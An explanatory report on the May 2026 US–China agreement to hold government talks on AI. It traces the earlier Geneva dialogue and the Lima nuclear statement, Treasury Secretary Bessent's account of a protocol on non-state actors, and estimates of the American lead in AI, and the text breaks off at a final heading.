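# The US–China agreement of May 2026 to hold government talks on AI

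## What happened in Beijing in May 2026?

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI). The visit was the first to China by an American president since 2017. The two governments issued no joint text on AI. An American official announced the talks on 14 May, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed them on 19 May, in different words and with less detail.

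American and Chinese companies build the world's most capable AI systems, so any rules the two governments agreed on would cover most of those systems. At the summit, though, AI was a minor topic compared with trade, Taiwan and the war in Iran.

### The terms

The AI models at issue are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. In the spring of 2026, the frontier model that most worried American officials was Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic described it as very good at finding weaknesses in software and, as the Miami Herald reported, released it only to a small number of chosen users.

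Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, little by little until the model's output becomes useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off customers. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights so that anyone can download them, modify them and run the model, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

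A rival can also benefit from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. In the dispute between Washington and Beijing, those goods are mainly the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. American rules bar Chinese technology firms from buying the most advanced chips made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, according to SpaceWar's coverage of the summit. Export controls can also apply to the models themselves. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026.

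A readout is a government's summary of a private meeting, as Michigan Public's *Cordial Trump-Xi meeting is a 'good sign,' says longtime U.S. diplomat* (2026) explained. Each side writes its own and decides what to leave out, without needing the other's approval. There is no joint text on AI, so the public record of what the two presidents agreed consists of these readouts and what officials told reporters.

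### From the preparations to the Chinese confirmation

Trump had planned to travel in early April but postponed the trip because of the war in Iran. News of possible AI talks came out on 6 May, a week before he left. According to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering putting AI on the summit's agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was leading the American side of the proposed talks, and China had not yet chosen his counterpart.

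On 13 May in South Korea, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier and his counterpart in the trade negotiations. They met to prepare for the summit, according to Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Trump landed in Beijing that evening.

The formal talks took place on the morning of 14 May in the Great Hall of the People. They lasted more than two and a quarter hours, according to Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?* (2026). Bessent sat on the American side with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. He Lifeng attended for China, along with Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Cai Qi, a senior party official. The Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), is fairly full, covering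 Taiwan, trade, the Middle East, Ukraine and Korea, but it does not mention AI. The passages of the American readout that Fox News quoted focus on market access, Chinese investment, farm purchases and the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

Bessent announced the AI talks the same day, before the summit was over, in an interview with the business channel CNBC. He said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act for no government, such as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations. Lawder, who covered the interview for Reuters, wrote that the delegations were still discussing "guardrails", the officials' loose word for limits or safety measures on AI. Bessent was therefore announcing something the two sides intended to do.

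On 15 May Xi received Trump at Zhongnanhai, the walled compound where China's leaders work. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the exchange; a moment later he said that they were going to work together. In Beijing the same day, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the presidents' talks had led to anything on AI. Guo replied only in general terms about developing AI for the good of all.

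Two longer official accounts followed, and neither mentions AI. Late on 15 May, Wang Yi took seven questions on the results of the summit, and the ministry published the session as *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He mentioned student exchanges and the Temple of Heaven. On 17 May, the White House issued its own list of results, the *Fact Sheet* (2026), which covers topics ranging from rare earths to poultry.

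China confirmed the agreement on Tuesday 19 May. Guo, answering a question from the state broadcaster CCTV, said that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. His words are in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). The news agency AFP, in The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026), treated the statement as confirmation of what Bessent had said. It did confirm his central point, although Guo did not mention a protocol. Guo's statement is also the best evidence that an agreement existed, because until then only Americans had described one, and the White House had left it out of its written list.

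### Why a treasury secretary spoke for the AI talks

Banks drew Treasury Secretary Bessent's attention to AI. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that financial institutions had warned him that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure exposed. They were particularly worried about the payment systems of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives could not take on all of that traffic if Fedwire failed. In April, after Anthropic had revealed what Mythos could do, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss the model.

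Bessent's role in AI policy then grew. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) described his "outsize role" in drafting an executive order on AI and his impatience with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom he thought too slow. Bessent also had more room to influence policy because David Sacks, the technology investor who had been a chief architect of the administration's AI policy, had stepped back from daily work on it earlier in the year, as Axios reported. By June Bessent was calling himself "one of the point people on our AI policy".

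He was also already in contact with Beijing through the trade negotiations with He Lifeng, which made him a convenient person to raise a new subject. But Bessent did not oversee the government's testing of AI models, and when CNBC asked him about the sale of Nvidia chips to China, he said the Commerce Department made such decisions. Other departments would have to carry out any understanding on how to test models, or any bargain that involved chips.

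### The rest of the summit's business

Xi told Trump that the two countries could come to "clashes and even conflicts" if Washington mishandled the question of Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. Trump said afterwards that he had listened and made no commitment either way, and that he would soon decide on a planned arms sale to the island. The Associated Press (2026) judged that Taiwan had unexpectedly dominated the trip, together with the idea of a new framework for relations between the two powers.

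The framework is called "constructive strategic stability". China defines it as a relationship in which cooperation is the mainstay, competition stays within proper limits, differences remain manageable and both sides can expect peace. Wang Yi called it the most important political understanding of the summit and said it would guide relations for the next three years and beyond. The White House accepted the phrase in slightly different form and added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The wording was partly American to begin with, since the US government had adopted the term "strategic stability" in February 2026, as a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* pointed out. Talks on AI fit within this framework, but the phrase does not oblige either government to hold them.

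The two governments also published separate accounts of most other subjects. The table draws mainly on the comparison in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), published a week after the visit.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New bodies | A Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment | The same two boards |
| Aircraft | China approved a first purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft | China would buy 200, and the US would guarantee engines and parts |
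| Farm goods | China would buy at least $17 billion a year until 2028, besides soybeans | Better market access in both directions, with no sum |
| Tariffs | No mention in official statements | Talks on matching tariff cuts covering $30 billion or more of goods |
| Iran | No nuclear weapon, an open Strait of Hormuz and no tolls on shipping | The presidents discussed the Middle East; Wang Yi called for the strait to reopen |
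| Taiwan | No mention in official statements | The most important issue between the two countries |

Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, told Michigan Public that the inconsistencies on farm goods, tariffs and rare earths were minor. Some look larger at first. Trump told reporters on the plane that nobody had brought up tariffs, while Wang Yi counted tariff cuts among the results. Both may have been right, since Xi credited the economic results to the trade teams' work in South Korea the day before, not to his own conversation with Trump. A subject could evidently be part of the summit's outcome even if it was missing from Trump's account or the White House's list.

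The visit produced few specific public commitments, according to *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026), a news brief from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Neither leader announced anything specific on chip sales. The one-year truce in the tariff war, which the two presidents had reached in South Korea in October 2025, was due to expire on 10 November. *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026) listed its extension among the matters still pending, along with a guaranteed supply of rare earths.

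### A decision to talk

Even by that modest standard, the AI agreement contained little detail. The aircraft purchase came with a number, and the Board of Trade had a name and a field of work, but the two presidents agreed only that their governments would talk about AI. In May neither side published a date for a first meeting, a list of delegates or an agenda, and Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* noted that Guo had given no details of how the dialogue would proceed. The two sides did not set a date until September, when they scheduled an AI dialogue for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

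Reports that Trump and Xi signed an AI "pact" in Beijing are therefore wrong. On the day Trump left, the headline of Creative Collaboration's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* (2026) included the words "Nothing was signed". Bessent's use of the word "protocol" may have contributed to the mistake. In diplomacy a protocol is often a formal instrument, sometimes an addition to a treaty, but he seems to have meant working practices that the two sides had yet to write.

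A treaty binds the states that join it, and even a non-binding memorandum gives each side a text to hold the other to. The understanding of May 2026 had no written terms and no deadline, so either president could have let the matter drop without breaking a written commitment.

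## What AI talks had the two countries held before?

Before May 2026 the American and Chinese governments had held one official meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold such talks at a summit in November 2023. When they discussed AI again at a summit a year later, they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks sixteen months later.

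### Woodside, November 2023

Biden met Xi on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country estate near San Francisco. For much of the meeting, they discussed contacts that the two countries wanted to resume, such as calls between military commanders and joint work against the fentanyl trade. AI was a newer topic, and the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on it, in which the two leaders agree to use government talks to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer.

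The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), also lists government talks on AI among the results but does not mention any risks from AI. Xi described AI as an area of common interest for the two countries, like climate change or agriculture. At the same meeting, he complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were holding back China's development and asked Biden to lift the sanctions.

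Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement to hold AI talks a "modest deliverable". They noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear.

### Geneva, May 2024

Officials met six months later, on 14 May 2024. The day before, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) gave the purpose as an exchange of views on how each government understood and tried to address the risks of advanced AI. The Americans also had a complaint to raise. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that an American official had told reporters Beijing was using AI for civilian, military and security purposes in ways that harmed the security of the United States and its allies.

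Two officials led the American delegation. Tarun Chhabra was in charge of technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for new technologies. The Commerce Department, which administers export controls, sent officials as well. On the Chinese side the leader was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. According to the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs published in English, he brought officials from five other bodies:

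- the science ministry;
- the industry ministry;
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and writes most of China's binding rules on AI;
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner;
- the Communist Party's central office for foreign affairs.

Each government published its own summary of the talks and included a complaint about the other. In a second statement, issued on 15 May, the White House said the American side had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but it gave no examples. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted as background that China runs one of the world's most intrusive systems of digital surveillance, partly with AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on China's AI industry.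 Washington had already limited sales of advanced chips to China, and in August 2023 Biden had ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI.

The two sides also differed over who should set rules for AI worldwide. China wanted the United Nations to lead, while the American statement referred to building a global consensus and did not mention the UN. The two governments agreed on little. Both said that AI brought opportunities and risks, and that they would keep to what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. They announced no joint statement, shared project or date for another meeting. Both sides nevertheless called the discussion constructive. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* later judged that it had been a meeting for "setting up the table", not designed to produce quick results.

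### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two countries were cooperating more easily at the UN. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution led by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. On 1 July it adopted one led by China on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's text, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Such resolutions do not bind governments, so Washington and Beijing gave up little by supporting them.

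In their Geneva summaries, both governments were addressing other countries as well as each other, and they used vocabulary that also appears in the resolutions. Project Syndicate noted that the Americans spoke of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, while the Chinese wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe, and fair" and stressed the role of the UN.

### Why no second round followed

The two governments came close to arranging another meeting in August 2024, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi near Beijing for two days. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) says they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions "next steps" on AI safety but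 not a second round. Less than three months later, Trump won the presidential election.

Several Americans have since explained why the Geneva meeting achieved so little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Rush Doshi, who had worked on the talks in the Biden administration, told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing had limited what they could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency (summarised in The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*). Ryan Hass, a former White House official, called the meeting "shambolic" and said that neither government had done the diplomatic work of settling an agenda beforehand, in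 a conversation that the Brookings Institution published as Hass and Edelman (2026), *From Geneva*.

The list of participants does not fully support Doshi's complaint, since the Chinese science and industry ministries and the internet regulator all took part. The delegation's leadership is more revealing, because it came from the foreign ministry's North America department, which handles relations with the United States. Geopolitechs suggested that Beijing saw the AI talks mainly as a way to steady those relations, much as it had earlier used talks on climate. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan noted that the ministry's arms control department coordinates its work on AI, and he thought that department would be better suited to lead a delegation.

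Although the first meeting was badly prepared, the Chinese side still announced a second in August. The lack of a date and the change of government in Washington probably hindered it at least as much as the poor preparation did. Chip controls were another obstacle. According to Singer, in 2024 the United States rejected the idea of easing them in return for Chinese safety commitments. An analysis from the Singapore research school RSIS (2024), written a week after the Geneva meeting, had already warned that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the general state of the relationship.

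### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi last met as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records their shared view that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses almost the same words. There was again no joint text, but the two readouts match on this point, unlike those from Woodside. Only the American readout adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

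Sullivan explained the statement to reporters the same day, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement and called it a basic principle on which they could build. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this field.

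China seems to have needed persuading. A reporter reminded Sullivan that only a few months earlier Beijing had declined to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not discuss why China had changed its position. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited earlier reports that Washington had pressed a reluctant China for the agreement. It suggested that this reluctance might be reflected in the Chinese readout, which put the sentence on the agreement at the very end of the main text. Even a single sentence was unusual, because China was avoiding other nuclear talks at the time. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that China had not given a substantive answer to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risk and had declined to schedule another meeting on arms control.

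The sentence is also narrow, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves out the many other possible military uses of AI, such as in the early-warning systems that alert leaders to an attack. It includes no way of checking whether either side complies. Press accounts that describe it as an agreement to keep AI away from nuclear weapons therefore overstate its scope. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and has proposed that the two countries work out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risk.

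*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, called the results of the Biden-era talks modest and the Lima statement the most significant of them. It is uncertain how much the Geneva dialogue contributed to that statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, credited the dialogue with producing it, and the American readout from Lima describes it as building on the dialogue. But neither side's summary of the Geneva meeting mentions nuclear weapons, and the two governments had other channels, including Sullivan's meetings with Wang Yi.

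When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

### The gap under Trump

Many people expected Trump's administration to restart the AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs, but it showed little interest. When American and Chinese officials negotiated about AI in 2025, they mostly discussed chip exports and computing power. The second round that Wang Yi and Sullivan had agreed on never took place.

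Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025 in Busan, South Korea, where the main result was the truce in the tariff war. They also discussed AI, but accounts differ on how firmly they committed to cooperating on it. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) describes AI as one of several areas that the two sides listed as promising for cooperation. The article *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that the two presidents agreed to "work together" on AI. The Fudan description is safer, because neither account mentions a date, a delegation or a revival of the Geneva dialogue, and no official AI talks followed over the next six months.

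### Unofficial talks

Throughout this time, experts and former officials from the two countries also met without speaking for their governments. Diplomats call such talks Track II, and official talks Track I. The longest-running Track II talks on AI and national security, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, had lasted seven years by mid-2026. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, told Hass that such meetings let people try out ideas while "governments have total deniability". He added that officials rarely have time to spend a hundred hours on one question, and that they can use the results or ignore them. Hass described the progress as very uneven, with some meetings that seemed to lead nowhere and then sudden advances.

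Other groups met during the same period. American and Chinese experts gathered in Thailand in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI was "just too important right now". Another group held its second meeting by video on 7 August 2024. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) led the Chinese delegation, which included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. The American chairs were Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024).

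In early 2026, some Chinese participants in these circles began publicly calling for official talks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for the government dialogue to be revived. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

Three American researchers travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in late April to talk about loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too capable and independent for people to oversee or correct. Their report, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), describes presentations at two conferences and private discussions with researchers, officials and people from industry. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks, though all three had favoured such talks before they left.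 It is hard to measure what trips like theirs contribute, but because of them and the longer-running groups, some people on each side knew one another and had discussed the likely topics before the governments took them up.

### How AI came onto the summit's agenda

The release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 raised concern about AI in both capitals, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first public sign of official talks was the Wall Street Journal's report of 6 May, which named Liao Min, a vice finance minister, as the official China had involved so far. The plan was for regular meetings on AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using openly available tools. The two governments were also discussing an AI hotline, according to The Decoder's summary.

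American officials were more cautious when they briefed reporters on Sunday 10 May. They said they were increasingly worried about advanced models being developed in China and that the two countries needed "a channel of communication". But one official said that its form was "yet to be determined" and that the summit was a chance to see whether to set one up at all (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026, *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade*). The same official said China had told Washington privately that it had no interest in discussing nuclear arms control, so AI was one of the few security subjects on which Beijing was willing to start new talks. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether either country could trust the other to respect any norms they agreed on.

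Beijing revealed less before the summit. When a journalist asked about the reported dialogue, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the two sides were in contact about Trump's visit and there was nothing specific to announce. Scholars at Fudan University took this as a hint that diplomats were working on the subject. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, was more open in an interview and suggested that the two countries should compete to be safer and "check brakes before setting off".

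Bessent and He Lifeng had their last chance to prepare on 13 May, when they met for about three hours in South Korea. According to Stratfor's *China, U.S.: Summit Prep Points to Limited Trade Accommodations, Taiwan Friction* (2026), the subjects Reuters reported included tariffs, semiconductors, rare earths, agriculture and the war in Iran, but not AI. The best evidence that AI came up anyway is that Liao Min attended, along with Li Chenggang, China's lead trade negotiator, as Daily Sabah reported. This evidence is indirect, because Liao also took part in the trade negotiations. Bessent announced the AI talks the next day, so the two governments had probably agreed to them at least in principle by then, whether in South Korea or through earlier contacts.

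### The arrangements of 2024 and 2026

The new talks had different leaders from those in Geneva, and they were much closer to the trade negotiations.

| | Geneva, 2024 | Plans in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury Department, under Bessent |
| Chinese lead | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | None named in May; a vice finance minister took part in early contacts |
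| Purpose stated by the US | Compare how the two governments understand and handle the risks of advanced AI | Work out best practices that keep powerful models away from non-state actors |
| Purpose stated by China | Global rules for AI, with the UN in the lead | No details in May |
| Relation to trade talks | Separate meeting of diplomats and technology officials | Same senior officials as the trade talks |

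The United States had a narrower, more practical aim in 2026 than in 2024, when the two delegations were to explain their views to each other. Semafor reported that Bessent named a specific danger, the spread of powerful models to non-state actors. Such misuse threatens both countries, so it is easier to discuss than China's own use of AI. China's aims took longer to become clear. In July it was still deciding which ministries to send, and it wanted technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz (2026). If so, Beijing now wanted the kind of meeting that American officials said they had wanted in Geneva.

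The choice of ministries remained awkward on both sides. Sheehan thought He Lifeng was the natural counterpart for Bessent because he already dealt with Bessent on trade and had once run the National Development and Reform Commission, which now coordinates AI policy across the Chinese government. Sheehan considered the Cyberspace Administration the best partner for testing models, but it has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials. The finance ministry, where Liao Min works, has hardly any direct role in AI policy.

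The AI talks were linked to trade by their timing as well as by the choice of officials. A dialogue on AI in September took place during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Fudan scholars saw a practical advantage in this, because the trade teams met often and had a working channel, whereas the Geneva dialogue had depended on a special meeting that nobody managed to repeat. They also expected the link to shift the AI talks towards export controls. Xi had complained about those controls at Woodside, as had Yang Tao's delegation in Geneva, and in 2026 AI went to officials already bargaining over tariffs and rare earths. A Chinese request for chips in exchange for cooperation on safety would be easier to raise in that setting.

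## What did Bessent and Trump say had been agreed?

The fullest American account of the agreement from the days around the summit comes from Bessent's interview with CNBC on 14 May and Trump's exchange with reporters on his flight home a day later. Trump did not mention non-state actors or the protocol Bessent had announced, and the White House left AI out of its written list of results.

### Bessent's interview with CNBC

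Joe Kernen of CNBC's *Squawk Box* interviewed Bessent in the afternoon, Beijing time. The presidents' first meeting had ended at noon, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), so Bessent already knew how it had gone. When Kernen first asked about concrete progress, Bessent listed purchases, a board of trade and a board of investment, and called the economic items "the deliverables", according to CNBC's transcript (2026). AI came up later, when Kernen asked about Anthropic and the hackers who might use Mythos. Bessent described how fast the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were improving, then brought up the talks with China without being asked.

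The two "AI superpowers", he said, "are going to start talking". He did not say that Xi had agreed to anything. He first spoke of discussing guardrails in the future, but a few minutes later he referred to discussions with the Chinese as if they were already going on. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), a Reuters report, uses the present tense. The transcript is consistent with talks having already begun but does not confirm it.

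Bessent said only that the protocol would cover how to "go forward with best practices for AI", and he named none of those practices. CNBC's article reported that the countries had "unveiled a protocol", but according to its transcript, Bessent had said they were going to set one up. He came closest to giving examples when he described what the US government was doing at home. It was consulting the three companies about their new models, and the Treasury was helping the 11 largest banks repair weaknesses in their software, with regional banks to follow. It also planned to share the large banks' data with small ones. He did not suggest doing any of this with China, and some of it would be hard to share, because anyone with a list of unrepaired weaknesses could use it to attack the banks.

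The protocol was meant to make sure that non-state actors "don't get ahold of these models". A criminal group could steal a model's weights, sign up for access under a false name, or download an open-weight model. Better security at the developer would help prevent theft, and customer checks would help catch false names. Only limits on publication would stop downloads, and those would conflict with the practice of China's leading developers. Bessent did not say which of these routes he had in mind. Lawder wrote of keeping bad actors from "exploiting" the models, which is a wider aim because people can also misuse models they have legal access to.

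This purpose also leaves out governments' own use of AI. Axios pointed out before the summit that Anthropic had accused Beijing in November 2025 of using Anthropic's Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's electronic spying, was already testing Mythos. A protocol on non-state actors would restrict neither government, which probably made it easier to propose.

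Bessent's remark that "what we don't want to do is stifle innovation" was about the three American companies, not China. In the transcript it follows his praise of them as partners of the US government, and it explains why Washington was trying to get both innovation and safety from them. Lawder placed it directly after a sentence on the American lead over China, where it looks like a condition for the talks. It does have some bearing on the talks, because Bessent added that everything the companies had done so far was voluntary. If that continued, he could offer Beijing the companies' goodwill but could not guarantee what they would do.

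### The argument from the American lead

Near the end of the interview, Bessent said the United States could have "fulsome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead". (CNBC's article has "wholesome" instead of "fulsome"; he presumably meant "full".) He did not think the two countries would be having "the same discussions" if China were that far ahead. He concluded that America had to keep its lead, and said it would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world".

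Bessent's argument has two premises, that the United States was well ahead of China in May 2026 and that this lead made the talks possible. He did not make clear whether he meant that Washington was willing to talk because it had little to fear from a weaker rival, or that Beijing wanted to talk because it was behind. Lawder wrote that the lead was why Beijing was interested, which is the second meaning, but the transcript contains no such statement about Beijing's motives. Lawder also wrote that Bessent did not expect there would be any talks if China led, which is stronger than saying they would not be the same talks.

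The US government had tested the first premise two weeks earlier. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined, on nine sets of tasks in computer security, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability.

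On this measure, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. The newer GPT-5.5 had more than ten times higher odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's own results implied that it was only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and because two of the nine tests were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained their models on those two.

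Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American, but Stanford University's annual AI Index reported that the performance gap had "effectively closed", as quoted in Business Today (2026). Three later publications cover the months after the summit. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a still smaller gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap again.

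| Estimate | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek's own tests, as interpreted by CAISI | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI's tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | May 2026 | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6% |
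| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Could reach 9 months |

A lead of a few per cent and a lead of eight months can both be correct. When a test is easy for the best models, they all score close to the maximum, even if some are much more capable than others. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university mathematics contest. On the computer security test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from part of the tasks. The security gap matters most for Bessent's argument, because security was what had alarmed him and the banks. The real gap was probably even larger, because CAISI compared only publicly available models, which excluded Mythos.

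Some evidence suggests a smaller American lead. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been only four months behind the best closed ones. The best open-weight models were probably Chinese, in which case China was at most four months behind on Epoch's index. Chinese developers also dispute the American assessments. In July, Moonshot rated its new Kimi K3 model as comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, cited a joint assessment by the American and British governments against this claim in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

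Bessent was therefore right that America was ahead, and "substantially behind" was a fair description of China in computer security. But he also called the United States the "undisputed leader", and the Stanford report had challenged that view a month earlier. America's lead in investment was clearer. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on the same study, put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

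The second premise is much weaker. Official talks have started, lapsed and resumed since 2023. If Epoch AI is right that the United States has led throughout that period, its lead cannot explain why the talks began when they did.

In the comparable case of nuclear weapons, the United States was proposing arms control talks and China was declining them, even though China has far fewer weapons. A reporter on Trump's plane cited a Pentagon estimate of 600. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that an American official said in April that the United States had given Russia and China detailed suggestions for first steps, although diplomats could not confirm that a written version had arrived. This fits the idea that the stronger country is readier to propose talks, and counts against the idea that the weaker one wants them because it is behind. China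 may well fear that an agreement would make its inferior position permanent.

Nobody can test Bessent's claim about a world in which China leads, because China has never led. The months after the summit offer at best a partial test. The score gap narrowed, but *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments still held the first of their new AI dialogues in September. A defender of Bessent could reply that America was still ahead.

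### Shared fears as a rival explanation

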